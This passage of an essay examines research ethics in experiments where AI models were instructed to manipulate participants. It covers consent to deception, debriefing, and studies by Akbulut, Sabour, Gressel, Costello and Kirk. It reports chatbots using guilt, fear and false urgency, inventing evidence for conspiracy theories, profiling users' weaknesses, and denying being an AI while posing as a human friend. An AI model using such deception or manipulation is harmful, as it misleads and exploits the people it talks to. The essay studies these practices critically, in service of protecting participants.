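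The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, has the same weakness. It lets the participant end the experiment and requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop if it becomes dangerous. These safeguards work only if the participant feels free to leave and the scientist can still judge the danger, and neither was true in the Stanford prison experiment.

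Thirty years later the British psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran another mock prison, with 15 men, for a BBC television series. They split up the powers that Zimbardo had combined. Two clinical psychologists watched throughout and could demand that any participant leave. An independent panel of five people, chaired by a Member of Parliament, also monitored the study and could order changes or end it at any time. Giving outsiders that power was especially important because a broadcaster has an interest in conflict.

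The panel never had to overrule the researchers. Haslam and Reicher stopped the study on the eighth day of a planned ten, when some of the men were preparing to impose a harsh new regime. We can't say how much the panel contributed to that decision, because the researchers had also screened the men carefully and knew how the Stanford study had gone. The panel may have made it easier for them to stop, since they had less reason to hold out when it could overrule them.

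Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if the study causes unexpected serious harm. The committee may send someone to observe the study, and members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the review. HHS also requires consent forms to tell participants that they may stop at any time without penalty. But the rules do not require an independent observer, and a committee usually learns of trouble from the researchers, who may not notice it themselves, as Zimbardo at first did not.

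### Credit and cause

| Safeguard | Study often credited | Cause that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Professional limits on deception | Milgram | APA members' own ethical problems led to the 1953 rule. The debate over Milgram and later studies helped to shape the 1973 principles. |
| Debriefing | Milgram | Psychologists already had a duty to remove harmful after-effects in 1953. It became more important once they defended deception by saying that participants recover. |
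| Committee review before a study starts | Tuskegee | Medical experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, and the practice of the NIH's own hospital. The policy came six years before the Tuskegee revelations. |
| A legal requirement for ethics committees | Tuskegee, sometimes with Milgram and Humphreys | Tuskegee and other medical abuses. Senators also worried about behavioural experiments in prisons and mental hospitals. |
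| Review of surveys and observation | Humphreys | Officials' general worries about privacy. They cited no particular study. |
| The right to leave at any time | Milgram and Stanford | The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments. |
| An outside panel that can end a study | Stanford | Haslam and Reicher chose to have one, with Stanford as the obvious warning. The Common Rule does not require it. |
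| Agreement beforehand to being misled | None in particular | An effort to spare low-risk research a full review, in the revision that took effect in 2018. |

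## How well do consent to deception and debriefing work?

Researchers who deceive people usually defend it by saying that the participants agreed to take part and learned the truth afterwards. Psychologists have tested both defences. Few people seem to object when a consent form warns them that a study will mislead them, and a thorough debriefing can reverse a false belief within minutes. There is much less evidence on whether a warning would ruin a study of manipulation, or on whether the corrections last.

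### What can researchers ask people to agree to?

Before Dana talks to the chatbot, the researchers could tell her that the funds are imaginary and that the chatbot will push her towards the riskier one. This full disclosure would make her consent properly informed, but the researchers could no longer measure hidden manipulation.

Researchers studying the stimulant dexamfetamine gave participants only a general warning, in a consent form stating that some information "may be inaccurate". They then gave some people the drug and told them it was a placebo, and gave others a placebo and told them it was the drug. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, call the warning an understatement at best, because the researchers already knew they would lie to some of the people who signed.

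Miller and colleagues recommend authorised deception instead. In their model consent form, the researchers state that they "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and promise to explain at the end. They add that an independent ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks and benefits. Dana would then know that the researchers were deceiving her, but not whether the deception was about the funds, the chatbot or her bonus.

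*Honesty in Human Subject Research* treats asking for consent to deception as asking participants to waive their right not to be deceived. A debriefing can't replace that request. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for an injury caused by negligence, which makes up for some of the damage, though the victim's rights were still violated.

Some people may refuse to take part once they read the warning. Miller and colleagues reply that if many refuse, researchers have been recruiting people who did not want to be deceived, which is a reason to doubt the usual practice. That seems right, although the people who remain may be unusually trusting or confident, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

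People who authorise deception may still not have agreed to be manipulated by an AI. Under Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Someone might accept a false story about an investment product but refuse to let a chatbot use her loneliness to influence her. To meet that standard, researchers would probably have to tell her that the study may include attempts to influence her feelings or choices, even if they hid who would make them and why.

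Another approach, which Milgram suggested in 1977, is to describe the whole study, including the deception, to a group similar to the intended participants, and go ahead if most of them say they would have agreed. This keeps the real participants unsuspecting, but nobody has asked them whether they agree to be deceived.

The group may also be divided. In *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, researchers discussed several deceptive trial designs with people who included a GP and a psychiatrist. Nearly all of them thought deception could be acceptable in principle, but they reached no consensus on any of the designs. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) found that 78% of surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money, agreed that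 researchers should be allowed to lie about what a study is for. A researcher who relied on that majority would still be deceiving the other 22% against their wishes.

People's judgements also depend on the outcome. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, patients imagined receiving a placebo without knowing it, and rated how much trust they would lose on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.6 if their pain improved and 7.7 if it got worse. Researchers who consult a group beforehand can't tell them which outcome to imagine, and people are poor at predicting it. If Milgram had asked permission from the students who predicted that almost nobody would go to the end, they would presumably have imagined stopping early and not being upset afterwards.

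### Does a warning change the results?

Psychologists who study persuasion usually don't warn participants that someone will try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003) explain in *Forewarned and forearmed* that researchers assume warnings create resistance, and leave them out partly to get the largest possible change in attitude. Health campaigners rely on the same assumption when they prepare teenagers to resist pressure to smoke or drink.

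Miller and colleagues describe two early experiments that tested whether warning participants about deception changes results. In 1974 David Holmes and David Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had first learned that psychologists occasionally deceive people reported as much anxiety as the others and had similar pulse and breathing rates. In 1986 Richard Wiener and Pamela Erker had 68 students judge who was responsible in a rape case after hearing either the true verdict or a false one. Half had read that they "may be purposefully misinformed", which did not affect their judgements.

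Miller and colleagues advise caution about both results, because psychology students often know that psychologists deceive people. If the unwarned students were already suspicious, the experimenters were in effect comparing two warned groups.

Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (2010), tested the full version with 40 people, mostly students. They made a room look like a doctor's office and said they were testing a painkilling cream called Alevocaine against a "control cream". Both were ordinary moisturiser. They then heated patches of skin on each participant's forearm, secretly using less heat under the Alevocaine in the early trials so that it seemed to work. Finally, they applied the same heat to the skin under both creams and asked for pain ratings from 0 to 10.

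Half of the participants had read Miller and colleagues' warning paragraph in the consent form and heard the experimenter repeat it. On average, they rated the pain 1.05 points lower under the fake painkiller, Alevocaine, than under the control cream, compared with 1.40 points lower for the participants who weren't warned. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Nine of the 20 warned participants had wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug, as had seven of the other 20.

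Martin and Katz conclude that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect, but 40 people are too few to show that. Participants who were warned still clearly showed a placebo effect, but ratings varied so much from person to person that the warning could have reduced the effect by more than a point, which would be most of it, or increased it slightly.

Nobody in either group refused to take part, left early or withdrew their data. Of the warned participants, 90% later said the paragraph had made them curious, 30% said it had made them anxious, and one person said it had made them angry.

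Afterwards, 19 of the 20 people who had received the warning approved of it, although six of them had no strong preference. Of the 20 who had not received it, 17 did not wish they had. Most people approved of whatever had happened to them, which is another reason to be careful with Milgram's follow-up survey. Seven of the warned participants said they would have felt angry, disappointed or cheated without the warning, but nobody in the unwarned group reported such feelings. Martin and Katz suggest that some unwarned participants may have hidden their annoyance from the experimenter who had just deceived them. People may also overestimate how much a harmless deception would bother them.

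Rahwan and colleagues ran much larger experiments on a related question, whether people behave differently when they know what a study is about. They asked 927 online workers to flip a coin ten times and report the results, with 5 cents for each winning flip, so the workers could earn more by lying. The researchers told some workers that the study was about honesty, gave others a false purpose, and told the rest nothing about its purpose. In a second experiment, 1,209 workers reported the roll of a die, and some were told that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to make them suspicious. Telling workers a true or false purpose had no robust effect on how much they cheated.

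With so many participants, a large effect would have shown up. But anyone who reports their own coin flips for money can probably guess that the researcher is interested in honesty, so the workers who read the true purpose may not have learned much.

None of this shows that a warning would be harmless in a study of manipulation. People can act on their suspicion more easily when taking advice than when feeling heat in a pain experiment, because they can stop following the advice. Suspicion is one of people's main defences against manipulation, so a warning could change what the researchers want to measure. Smith and colleagues' on-screen warnings had a large effect of this kind, although people may forget a paragraph on a consent form by the third message.

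Researchers could test this fairly easily in an online study with a thousand participants. They could add Miller and colleagues' paragraph to half of the consent forms, chosen at random, and compare how much the AI influenced each group. If the effect shrank by only a tenth, it would be hard to justify leaving the warning out. If the effect disappeared, ethics committees would have to choose between honest consent and useful results.

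### What participants agreed to in two AI studies

Shen and colleagues, whose participants asked an AI for everyday advice, write that they treated their study as involving authorised deception. But their published consent form doesn't ask participants to agree to be misled. It asks them to wait for some information, saying that the researchers would "not describe all study details up front", to keep the results valid, and would explain more at the end.

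Participants also read that they might encounter "mild persuasive language" of the kind found in everyday online messages. This gave them some warning, and the researchers avoided dangerous topics such as self-harm. But some participants then talked to an AI that had been instructed to use tactics such as guilt, flattery and fear to make them more dependent on it or more willing to give up their data. A person would most want to know about those instructions before agreeing to take part.

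Some versions of the AI also used participants' questionnaire answers about their personality, moral values and goals in life. Participants had agreed to answer questions but could not have known from the consent form that a manipulative chatbot might use their answers. Murray's students were in a similar position when his team gave their essays to the lawyer, although the AI's conversations were far gentler than the lawyer's.

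In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults chatted for about a month with a companion called Day. They knew that Day was an AI, although it denied this when one of them teased it about eating pizza. They did not know that it had instructions either to dig into a topic or to keep changing the subject, or that the system was writing a psychological profile of each person and setting goals for the next conversation. For one participant, the goals included understanding why they felt guilty.

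The researchers revealed this in stages during a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own conversations and pointed out anything that struck them. Then they read anonymous extracts from other people's chats. After that, they saw Day's profile of them, its strategies, its stored memories and its goals. The researchers then explained the deception in full and offered to let participants withdraw their data.

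Some participants felt disenchanted, and one said she now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant didn't care, and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. A third was glad not to have known, because he would have kept "looking for, like, hooks". This is only one person's guess, but it supports the worry that warning people would change how they respond to a manipulative AI.

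The staged reveal benefited the researchers as well as the participants. The researchers wanted to record what participants believed before and after learning the truth, so participants spent the first half hour answering questions without knowing it. This delay is a minor drawback if they learn the truth the same day. Showing participants other people's chats is more questionable, because the people who wrote those chats had agreed that others might read them but did not know that fellow participants would.

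In its favour, everyone learned the truth from a person who could answer questions and notice if they were upset. Few online studies offer anything similar. Shen and colleagues' participants learned about the AI's hidden aim at the end of a roughly 20-minute session, and could contact the researchers with questions.

### Correcting a belief and repairing distress

A debriefing is meant to correct the false beliefs that the study created, which psychologists call dehoaxing, and to address how participants feel about the study and what they did in it. Oklahoma State University advises researchers to do both, by convincing participants that the deception really happened, repairing trust, and reassuring them that the situation, not their character, explains how they behaved.

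Debriefing can correct a participant's false beliefs without relieving their distress, or the reverse. A man who learns that Milgram's learner felt no pain no longer believes that he hurt someone, but he still knows that he was willing to. Dana might feel cheerful after her session and still think, weeks later, that cautious investors regret their caution.

False beliefs can persist after debriefing. In a 1975 experiment, the Stanford psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, whatever their real scores. The researchers then admitted that they had decided these results in advance. But participants who had heard they were good at the task still rated themselves as better at it than those who had heard they were bad.

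This probably happened because people had started to explain their results to themselves. A woman who hears that she is good at recognising genuine notes may remember that friends often confide in her. After the researcher withdraws the score, that memory still seems to show that she understands people.

The false beliefs mostly disappeared when the researchers also told participants that impressions often survive in this way, and why. Ross and his colleagues called this "process debriefing". After a manipulative AI study, researchers would tell Dana that the chatbot had instructions to push her. They would also explain that she may have come up with her own reasons for liking the volatile fund during the conversation, and that these will still seem convincing unless she looks at them again.

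A debriefing can only work if participants read it. Rahwan and colleagues recorded how long their online workers spent on the debriefing page. Those who said researchers had deceived them before spent 13.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for those who said this had never happened. Eight seconds is too short to take in an explanation of how beliefs persist. Google DeepMind's researchers dealt with this problem by quizzing participants on the debriefing.

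False memories may be a particular problem for studies with chatbots. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked them questions about it, some of them misleading. One group answered questions from a language-model chatbot that confirmed their mistakes. They formed about three times as many false memories as people who got no misleading questions, and they still had about as many a week later. The experiment was about how false memories form, so it doesn't show how well a debriefing would remove them.

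Some evidence on debriefing is encouraging. In *Fool Me Twice* (2020), Gillian Murphy and colleagues went back after six months to people who had read invented news stories about Ireland's abortion referendum and then learned that they were false. False memories of those stories had become much less common. But it is harder to identify everything a chatbot implied during a long personal conversation than to label an invented news story as false.

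### A debriefing that argued back

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI conversation could undo the effects of the first. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes.

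Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they had read in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. That warning is close to the wording that Miller and colleagues called an understatement. In three of the four experiments, the researchers had explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the studies exempt.

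The table shows how far the average rating moved.

| Experiment | AI model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | up 13.6 points | down 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 | down 17.1 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | up 20.9 | down 18.5 |
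| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 | down 25.3 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. People who talked to it ended up 14 points less convinced of those theories. In the first experiment, as in Sabour and colleagues' study, people liked an AI that was misleading them. They thought the AI that argued for conspiracies had better arguments and was more collaborative than the one that argued against them.

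When the AI had argued for a theory, the debriefing had two parts. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. After that, they rated the theory a third time.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points between the misleading conversation and the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. The correction also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, where GPT-4o gave the correction after newer models had misled participants. One participant's belief that the government might be controlling people with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after talking to the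 AI, then fell to 10 after the correction.

This is much better than the standard debriefing in Ross's experiment. One reason may be that Ross's team only took evidence away, whereas the second AI gave people new evidence against the theory. Unlike a printed page, the second AI could also respond to each participant's own conversation.

But people ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start, so the debriefing did more than restore their earlier opinions. That seems fine here, because a fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. It would be a problem in a study of political opinions, where researchers shouldn't leave participants with different views. Shen and colleagues tested beliefs on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether AI can provide emotional support. A debriefing can tell participants that the AI had a hidden aim, but there is no agreed answer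 to give them. Shen and colleagues don't list any belief rating after their debriefing, so we don't know whether it restored participants' earlier beliefs.

The results also can't separate the effects of the two parts of the debriefing, because participants rated the theory only after both. The written admission might have produced most of the effect. Some people may also have given a low rating because they had just confirmed, in effect, that they knew the AI had misled them. To find out what the conversation added, researchers would need to compare the full debriefing with the written page alone.

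A bigger gap is that participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, and Costello and colleagues describe no later follow-up. In an earlier study by Costello and two of the same colleagues, people whom an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory were still less convinced of it two months later. This suggests that the correction could last, but also that an AI's arguments in general can have lasting effects. Weeks later, someone might remember a striking invented detail and forget the rebuttal.

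In the first experiment, the misleading conversations also raised belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed and increased trust in AI. The researchers measured these two effects before the debriefing but not after it. They also didn't ask whether participants felt foolish or upset when they learned what the AI had done. Average ratings don't show how many people still believed a theory more after the debriefing than they had at the start.

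Debriefing may be harder when an AI misleads participants with true claims. In the third experiment, when the AI had to stick to accurate claims, only 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. The AI misled people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A debriefing AI that rebuts false claims would have little to rebut in such a case, so the debriefing would have to explain what the facts left out.

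Costello and colleagues limited the harm to bystanders. To find out whether people would spread the theories online, they had participants write practice posts and say how likely they would be to share them, but published none of the posts. They took far more care over correcting beliefs than most researchers in this field, and other teams could easily copy the method.

### Do deceived participants come to lasting harm?

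Psychologists have deceived a great many people in experiments, so they should have noticed by now if deception left most participants bitter or distrustful. *Deception in Experiments* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2008) collected figures on how common the practice is. In a leading social psychology journal, 73% of the articles in 1978 involved deception, and the share fell to between a third and two-fifths in the 1990s. In another leading journal, 53% of the studies published in 2002 used deception.

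Reviewers have often concluded that participants take deception well. Hertwig and Ortmann quote a 1988 review by Larry Christensen, who wrote that participants "do not seem to mind being misled". But they point out that Christensen left out his own earlier experiments, in which he had concluded that people who knowingly take part in a manipulative experiment will try to resist manipulation in later ones. Both findings may be right, since people can accept having been deceived and still be wary in later experiments.

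In 1998, Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff found that students they had deceived and then debriefed reported few bad feelings about it, but became more suspicious of psychology experiments and were still suspicious three months later.

Researchers disagree about whether such suspicion changes results. *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject* (Calder, 1970) reports that people's history in experiments affected their attitudes to research but not their performance. In a review for economists, Hertwig and Ortmann (2002) concluded that being deceived makes people suspicious, and that this probably affects the decisions of a fair number of them. In Rahwan and colleagues' experiments, previously deceived workers were more suspicious and paid closer attention to the stated purpose, but they cheated no more or less than others.

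Even a modest rise in suspicion matters for a study of manipulative AI. Only 11% of the workers in Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment said that no researcher had ever deceived them. If frequent participants have learned to look for deception, an online experiment may underestimate how easily an AI could manipulate people who have no reason to expect it. Researchers may then deceive participants without getting the unsuspecting behaviour that was meant to justify the deception.

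Asking participants afterwards whether they were suspicious is unreliable, because they often don't admit what they know. In a 1998 experiment by Brad Sagarin and colleagues, a confederate gave 81 participants the answer to the task beforehand, and only one of them admitted it.

The evidence on harm has a similar weakness, because surveys of online workers miss anyone who left after a bad experience. Among workers who said that researchers had never deceived them, 31% expected to lose trust in researchers if it happened. Martin and Katz's results suggest that such predictions may be too pessimistic, but this one comes from the people who have had the least chance to get used to deception.

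Most of these experiments also used mild deceptions. Researchers lied about a moisturiser, a verdict, or the purpose of a coin game, and nobody had much reason to feel ashamed afterwards. Ethics committees are supposed to turn down anything much harsher, so the evidence that deception is harmless comes mainly from deceptions that committees already considered harmless. That evidence can't support a study in which a chatbot spends weeks learning what makes someone feel guilty or alone and then uses it. Among these studies, the month-long study with Day comes closest, but it involved only 22 people, and the chatbot's hidden aim was only to steer the conversation.

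Researchers could contact participants again a month or two later and ask whether the planted belief has come back, whether they still think about the study, and whether they have become warier of research or of AI. The researchers would need to ask the same questions of a comparison group who had talked to an honest chatbot.

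## How do recent studies of manipulative AI treat their participants?

Researchers who let an AI manipulate volunteers for a few minutes mostly protect them by keeping the stakes low and telling them the truth immediately afterwards. When the conversations last days or weeks, researchers also monitor participants for distress. They report much less about how participants were doing a month after the study, although lasting harm would show up only then.

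### Invented charities and a closed browser

Dana's session follows one of nine experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each country, one experiment was about investments, one about a public policy and one about food supplements. About a third of the participants learned about the topic from cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim to win them over. For about half of them, the AI also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For the others, it was not supposed to deceive anyone or make things up.

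The cover stories were elaborate. In the policy experiments, the researchers claimed to be working with local civic organisations that did not in fact exist. After the conversation, they invited participants to sign a petition, and then to donate some or all of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to one of these organisations. In the health experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of a fictitious supplement.

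The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window during the study, because a quick search might have exposed the fake charities. The rule also took away a sensible defence, since many people look up an unfamiliar charity before giving it money. Outside the laboratory, an AI would have to persuade them despite what they found. Participants who began to doubt the researchers could not check up on them either, and could only carry on or quit.

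Akbulut and colleagues do not say outright whether participants received the money they thought they had given away. They call the bonus "guaranteed" and the donation "ostensible", which suggests that they paid everyone in full. If they instead kept a $3 donation to a charity they had invented, their deception caused the donor a small but real financial loss.

In the investment experiments, participants could stake an extra bonus, like Dana's £1, on what they were told was a replay of past markets, which might double or halve it. No replay took place, so the researchers had to decide afterwards how much to pay for each stake. Milgram's participants, by contrast, knew from the start that they would keep their $4.50 whatever happened. Paying everyone in the investment experiments at least their full stake, and saying so in the debriefing, would cost very little.

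At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. Google DeepMind (2026) lists this debriefing as a stage of the method in its summary of the research. A compulsory quiz is a good way to make sure that people take in the truth about the charities and the funds. But it can't show whether their opinions went back to what they were before, and Akbulut and colleagues do not report asking for those opinions again. This matters most in the policy experiments because the policies were real, such as a proposal to replace India's farm subsidies with payments straight into farmers' bank accounts. A participant may learn that the petition's sponsor was invented and still hold the view that the AI talked them into.

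The results suggest that a gentler study might have found nearly as much. In the policy experiments, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In the investment experiments, the AI with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing views, but no better at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. In the health experiments, it reversed more people's views. The extra manipulation sometimes made the AI more effective, but it often exposed participants to more process harm without measurably changing what they believed or did.

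Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt tended to influence people less than other conversations did. The AI may have turned to these tactics when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfired. But they are probably among the most unpleasant tactics to experience, so a future team could leave them out for a random half of its participants and see whether the results changed.

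### Bad advice about someone else's problem

Sabour and colleagues limited the possible harm by giving their 233 participants an imaginary person's problems. Each participant considered either three purchases, including a fitness tracker and a weight-loss medication, or three emotional problems, including criticism at work. Each problem came with four possible choices, one that was best and three that were harmful in different ways. A harmful purchase might come with subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget, while harmful responses to an emotional problem included avoiding it and blaming oneself. Participants rated the choices, discussed the problem with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the choices again.

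People who used a manipulative assistant had five to eight times the odds of rating the option it secretly favoured above the best one, compared with people who used a neutral assistant. The probability of doing so rose by a smaller factor. If 10% of people would have preferred the worse option anyway, five times the odds corresponds to about 36% of people and eight times to about 47%, which are still large effects for a short conversation.

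Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, but some were wary. Among participants whose assistant had a list of psychological tactics, 28.9% of those who discussed purchases mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with only 9.7% of those who discussed emotional problems. Researchers therefore can't count on participants to notice the manipulation and leave when the conversation is personal.

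Researchers also have a reason to make manipulation harder to notice. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their AI adviser on 12 volunteers, who often saw through it. The team then made its manipulation subtler for the main experiment. This was reasonable, since participants would have learned little from warnings about an obvious manipulator, but it made those who received no warnings less able to protect themselves.

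Sabour and colleagues excluded volunteers who reported a mental or physical health condition or were having treatment. Right after the experiment, they explained its real aims and their reasons, told participants the best choice for each problem, and gave them a contact for support. They could correct the bad advice directly because every problem had a best choice. Akbulut and colleagues would have found this hard to do with opinions about farm subsidies.

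However, the researchers also gave the assistants each participant's results from a personality questionnaire. They told the manipulative assistants to consider the weaknesses that go with a person's traits before choosing what to say. As in Shen and colleagues' study, participants may not have known that a manipulative AI would use their answers.

Strict screening also limits what a study can show, as it did in Burger's repeat of Milgram's experiment. Real manipulators may look for the people Sabour and colleagues turned away. Even in this healthier group, participants with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. We can't know from this study how much worse someone with depression would have fared, or whether people who recommend self-blame to an imaginary person would take that advice themselves.

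### A friend who did not exist

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend or court someone online, often spending weeks winning their trust, and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. Then they tested whether an AI could build trust, the part of the job that takes longest.

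The researchers told 22 participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, and believed that both were people. One was an AI posing as either a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. It waited before replying, made small typing errors and had instructions to deny being an AI. One participant asked the supposed engineer whether he was using AI to write his answers. The AI replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

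On the last day, both partners tried to get the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of this small group (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some of the difference may have come from the apps.

Press coverage in August 2026 made the experiment sound harsher than it was. In Vice, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) described one of each participant's two partners as "a human scammer". The human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. They and the AI used tactics from real scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic and nobody asked the participants for money.

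The ethics committee accepted the study as minimal risk, partly because people who message strangers online can never be sure who is at the other end. But someone who gets a message from a stranger has good reason to be careful. Here the researchers had introduced the two partners, and they had recruited participants from the first author's university and its networks. The participants relied on the university's good name, as Milgram's participants had relied on Yale's.

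Gressel and colleagues call their arrangement authorised deception, but they report that participants agreed only that the researchers could not tell them everything in advance. Participants in Shen and colleagues' study agreed to much the same thing.

The researchers protected participants unusually well during the week itself. Before the study began, they screened volunteers for severe distress, and the staff rehearsed an emergency. Software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day. A serious one would have ended the session and sent the participant to the university's counselling service.

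Gressel and colleagues report that nobody became distressed, but ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest. They may be right, since half an hour of texting every day is a lot to ask, but people who feel uneasy often give a polite excuse, especially to researchers they may know. It is also unclear whether those ten ever learned that one of their new acquaintances was an AI.

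The monitoring could catch distress during the conversations, but the worst moment for some participants may have come afterwards, when the researchers told them they had been talking to an AI. Learning the truth could relieve Milgram's participants, but here it meant that one person lost a friend. That participant, who had come to picture a programmer who worked from home, got bored and missed his parents, wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Another called the AI's company "almost addictive".

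Gressel and colleagues kept the study to seven days partly to limit attachment, and they let participants delete their data after the debriefing. They do not describe contacting participants after that. Phoning all 22 a week later would have taken little effort and might have shown whether the disappointment passed or whether some had become warier of real people online.

### Four weeks with a companion

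In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure people's attachment to AI. In their main trial, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed government policy.

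Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned one to each person. The warm versions expressed feelings, claimed experiences that no AI has had, and showed interest in getting closer to the user. They had no instructions to harm anyone, but simulated affection can win people over without giving them any reasons. The researchers fully explained their aims at the end, but it is unclear how much participants knew about those aims at the start.

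Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Those who talked to a warm version of the AI scored about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked to a cold one. Scores rose for everyone over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI. Participants at first found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but this gap shrank by 62% over the month. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the AI rose while enjoyment of it fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency.

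Kirk and colleagues estimate that this pattern would appear in one extra person for every 11 who talked to a warm AI about personal matters, compared with people who talked to a cold one about politics. About 400 participants had the warm, personal combination, so the trial may have produced the pattern in roughly 36 people who would not otherwise have shown it. The pattern can be very mild, because any rise in one score combined with any fall in the other counts, and it is far from a diagnosis of addiction. Still, the researchers caused these changes in order to measure them.

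The evidence of harm to participants' health is weaker. The warm versions made no measurable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general well-being after a month. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics, but about the same as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent better. That would be less serious than direct damage, although here too an average could hide a few people who did badly.

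Two ethics bodies approved the trial, and all participants gave informed consent. They received educational material each week and, at the end, a long explanation with advice about relationships with AI. During every conversation they could press a "Report Harm" button to stop and alert the researchers. They pressed it only for technical problems. Of the participants, 93.2% said they enjoyed the study.

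Both figures are less reassuring than they look. A button works well if an AI says something cruel or frightening, but it is much less useful against attachment, because a person who is growing fond of an AI doesn't feel that anything is wrong. Gressel and colleagues relied less on participants, since staff read the conversations. With 2,000 people talking every day, staff would have a lot to read, but software could pick out the conversations they should check. The enjoyment figure has the same weakness as Milgram's 84%. Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting an AI and enjoying it can move in opposite directions, so enjoyment can't show that attachment was harmless.

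Kirk and colleagues have yet to fully explain one of the weekly tasks, in which participants discussed their willingness to keep taking part in the study. The task was meant to measure influence, as were discussions of moral dilemmas and of giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. If the AI encouraged people to stay, the researchers were testing its influence over a decision that the right to withdraw protects. Participants also had a financial reason to stay, because they earned a bonus for each week they completed. An AI that someone has grown fond of might persuade them to continue just by asking, whereas Milgram's experimenter had to press people. The researchers plan to publish the results of these tasks separately, and they should then say what the AI was instructed to do.

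### When the AI goes away

When a study ends, participants lose access to the AI. Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between children and their parents, suggests how participants may react. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies the theory to AI. In this account, people who lose someone they turn to for comfort may feel grief and depression and long to have the relationship back.

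*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews and diaries from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. After a relationship ended, they often returned to it or came to see it differently. These people had chosen their companions, and most participants in a four-week trial will feel far less strongly about the AI they are given. But researchers who choose the AI, make it appealing and set the date when access ends take on some responsibility for how losing it affects participants.

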